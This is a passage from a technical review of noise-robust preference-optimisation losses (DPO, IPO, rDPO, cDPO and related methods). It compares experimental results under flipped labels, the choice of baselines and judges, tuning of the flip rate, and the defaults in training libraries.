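Their language-model experiments used statements that Anthropic wrote to test model behaviour. They trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B for two passes over the data, with 0 to 50% of the labels flipped, and averaged ten runs. The average embeddings of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 apart for "desire to remove safety precautions", and accuracy held up to a higher flip rate for the first. An instruction-tuned model had larger distances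 and did better, while a 3-billion-parameter model had smaller ones and did worse.

Im and Li suggest measuring this distance before training and choosing a robust method such as Dr. DPO if the distance is small. The measurement takes few resources, but they left robust losses to future work, so nobody has shown that the advice improves results. Agreeing or disagreeing with a statement is also much simpler than writing a long response.

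### Is IPO more robust than DPO?

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) compares four losses on labels whose errors were not random. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on 500 labelled pairs and used it to label up to 50,000 more. On HH-RLHF, the probe's labels matched the original ones only 57 to 62% of the time. They then trained models with DPO, IPO, CPO and KTO (which learns from single responses marked good or bad).

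They conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels and that DPO degrades unless the developer adds label smoothing. The table shows the probe-labelled models' percentage win rates on HH-RLHF, averaged over five models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each tie counts as half a win.

| Loss | Against the same loss on original labels | Against the same loss on random labels | Against the starting model |
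|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 31 | 52 | 60 |
| IPO | 62 | 54 | 53 |
| CPO | 39 | 53 | 48 |
| KTO | 43 | 74 | 52 |

The large differences in the first column are not evidence that IPO makes better use of noisy labels. IPO's 62% is relative to IPO on the original labels, and if a loss gains little from good labels, replacing them with bad ones can't do much harm. The starting model is a fairer baseline because it is the same for every loss, and DPO improved on it the most. On UltraFeedback and Nectar, IPO with probe labels lost to IPO with random labels for all five models. Some IPO runs also produced degenerate text.

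The evidence for label smoothing, which turns DPO into conservative DPO (cDPO), comes from the smallest model. Raising the smoothing from 0 to 0.4 reduced the share of comparisons it lost to a model trained with DPO on the original labels from 63% to 33%. Its share of wins rose only from 17% to 25%, and ties accounted for most of the drop in losses.

Earlier results for IPO are just as mixed. In Liang and colleagues' ROPO experiments, IPO beat DPO in three of the six tests with 40% of labels flipped. Details unrelated to noise correction can also affect how much performance a method loses to noise. In Ji and Wan's label-flip test, two earlier token-level methods, TIS-DPO and T-REG, dropped by 5.4% and 4.1%, also less than DPO.

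### Robust methods as other authors' baselines

Researchers have an incentive to tune their own method well, so a method's results in a rival's study are often more informative than those in its own paper. The table shows the difference in win rate between DPO and each of rDPO and cDPO, in percentage points, with positive values where DPO did worse. The ROPO figures are averages over two models and three datasets, and the RE-PO figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

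| Study and labels | rDPO | cDPO |
|---|---|---|
| ROPO, no added flips | −1.9 | −5.4 |
| ROPO, 20% flipped | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| ROPO, 40% flipped | +3.7 | −2.7 |
| RE-PO, Mistral-7B, no added flips | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| RE-PO, Llama-3-8B, no added flips | −3.5 | +0.5 |

In the ROPO tests, rDPO scored lower than DPO in all six settings without added label flips. With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO scored higher, but its lead was sometimes very small. With Mistral on UltraFeedback, for example, rDPO scored 86.96% and DPO 90.60% without added flips, while at 40% rDPO scored 83.23% and DPO 82.67%. Cao and colleagues also tested Hölder-DPO in the RE-PO study. It scored 1.5 points lower than DPO with Llama 3 and 1.6 points higher with Mistral.

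Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern on UltraFeedback without added label flips. Across three models and seven test sets, the average win rate against DPO was 46% for cDPO, 49% for the method they call rDPO and 50% for Dr. DPO. RSO, which has no noise correction, averaged 56%.

rDPO tends to do better than DPO when researchers flip many labels at random, as it did in the Trim-K and TPO studies, and slightly worse when they leave the labels unchanged. The SymPO paper found almost no difference between the two at any flip rate, perhaps because margins stayed small in its runs.

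### Why the results differ from the theory

In the ROPO experiments, Liang and colleagues searched for rDPO's best ε separately at each flip rate, so a lack of tuning does not explain the results. However, the values they tried apparently started at 0.1. If fewer than 10% of the original labels were wrong, every value overcorrected, which can make rDPO widen margins without limit. In the RE-PO study, Cao and colleagues don't report which flip rate they used for rDPO or whether they tuned Hölder-DPO.

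Published advice on the flip rate varies too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise, while Liang and colleagues cite 0.2 to 0.4. Across the lower range, the constant that rDPO adds to every gradient weight rises sixfold, from 0.06 to 0.33.

Added flips come on top of any noise already in the dataset. If 20% of the original labels are randomly wrong, flipping 40% of all labels makes 44% of them wrong. The 40% that researchers give rDPO as the "true" rate is then too low, and the constant should be 3.7, not 2. Natural errors may also follow patterns that no single rate describes.

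A judge can hide natural label errors entirely if it also produced the labels. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, and in the ROPO study it also judged the trained models. It would probably mark down a policy that departed from its mistaken labels, so this test can measure resistance to added flips but not to GPT-4's own errors. Changing the judge can also reverse a close result. For Qwen2.5-7B, Cho and colleagues' rDPO had a win rate against DPO on AlpacaEval 2 of 48.8% with the main judge and 51.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the small Vicuna set, it had 55.0% with the main judge and 48.8% with Claude.

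Some baselines may not be the method their name suggests. Cho and colleagues credit rDPO to Park and co-workers, not to Chowdhury and colleagues, so it is unclear which loss they ran. *DARC* (2026) uses the name rDPO for a loss that assumes the worst label reliability within a range. That loss holds margins down, whereas the original rDPO pushes them up. The ROPO preprint gives the cDPO formula with its two weights swapped, which would train the policy against most labels. This is probably a misprint, because cDPO stayed close to DPO in several tests. Still, the swap makes cDPO's 24-point deficit with Mistral on UltraFeedback at 40% flips hard to interpret.

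### From the theorem to a real training run

Most of the proofs assume fixed features. Im and Li offer the best evidence that such a result can hold under full training. In their experiments, full training produced the trends their theorem predicts, though only for one-token answers. Coverage is a harder problem, since it was too weak for a useful bound even in the main Trim-K experiment, which used 384 fixed features.

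Developers must also guess ε, c, K or the radius, or tune it on held-out labels that are noisy too. If those labels are flipped at random at rate ε, a model with a true ranking accuracy of a has a measured accuracy of ε + (1 − 2ε)a. The better model still scores higher on average, but at ε = 0.4 a two-point lead shrinks to 0.4 points, which is too small to detect with a few thousand test pairs. If the held-out labels share a systematic error with the training labels, tuning will favour the setting that reproduces that error.

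No test of a robust preference loss has used a policy with more than 14 billion parameters. Im and Li's results suggest that stronger models separate good and bad responses more clearly and so tolerate more noise. If so, a robust loss might help them less, but nobody has tested this on a frontier model.

### What training libraries offer

Standard libraries include the two oldest corrections but turn them off by default. Hugging Face's TRL uses the plain DPO loss by default. A user who selects rDPO must also set the flip rate, because at its default of zero, rDPO is identical to DPO. EasyDeL offers the same option with the same defaults. The DPO losses in PyTorch's torchtune (`DPOLoss`) and ModelScope's Trinity-RFT (`trinity.algorithm.policy_loss_fn.dpo_loss`) have a label-smoothing setting, also zero by default.

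With these defaults, anyone who follows a library's standard settings will most likely use plain DPO. Zephyr-7B-β, the open model that supplied one of the DPO baselines in the ROPO study, was trained with plain DPO. The libraries show which losses developers can easily run, but not which ones large companies use in their own training.
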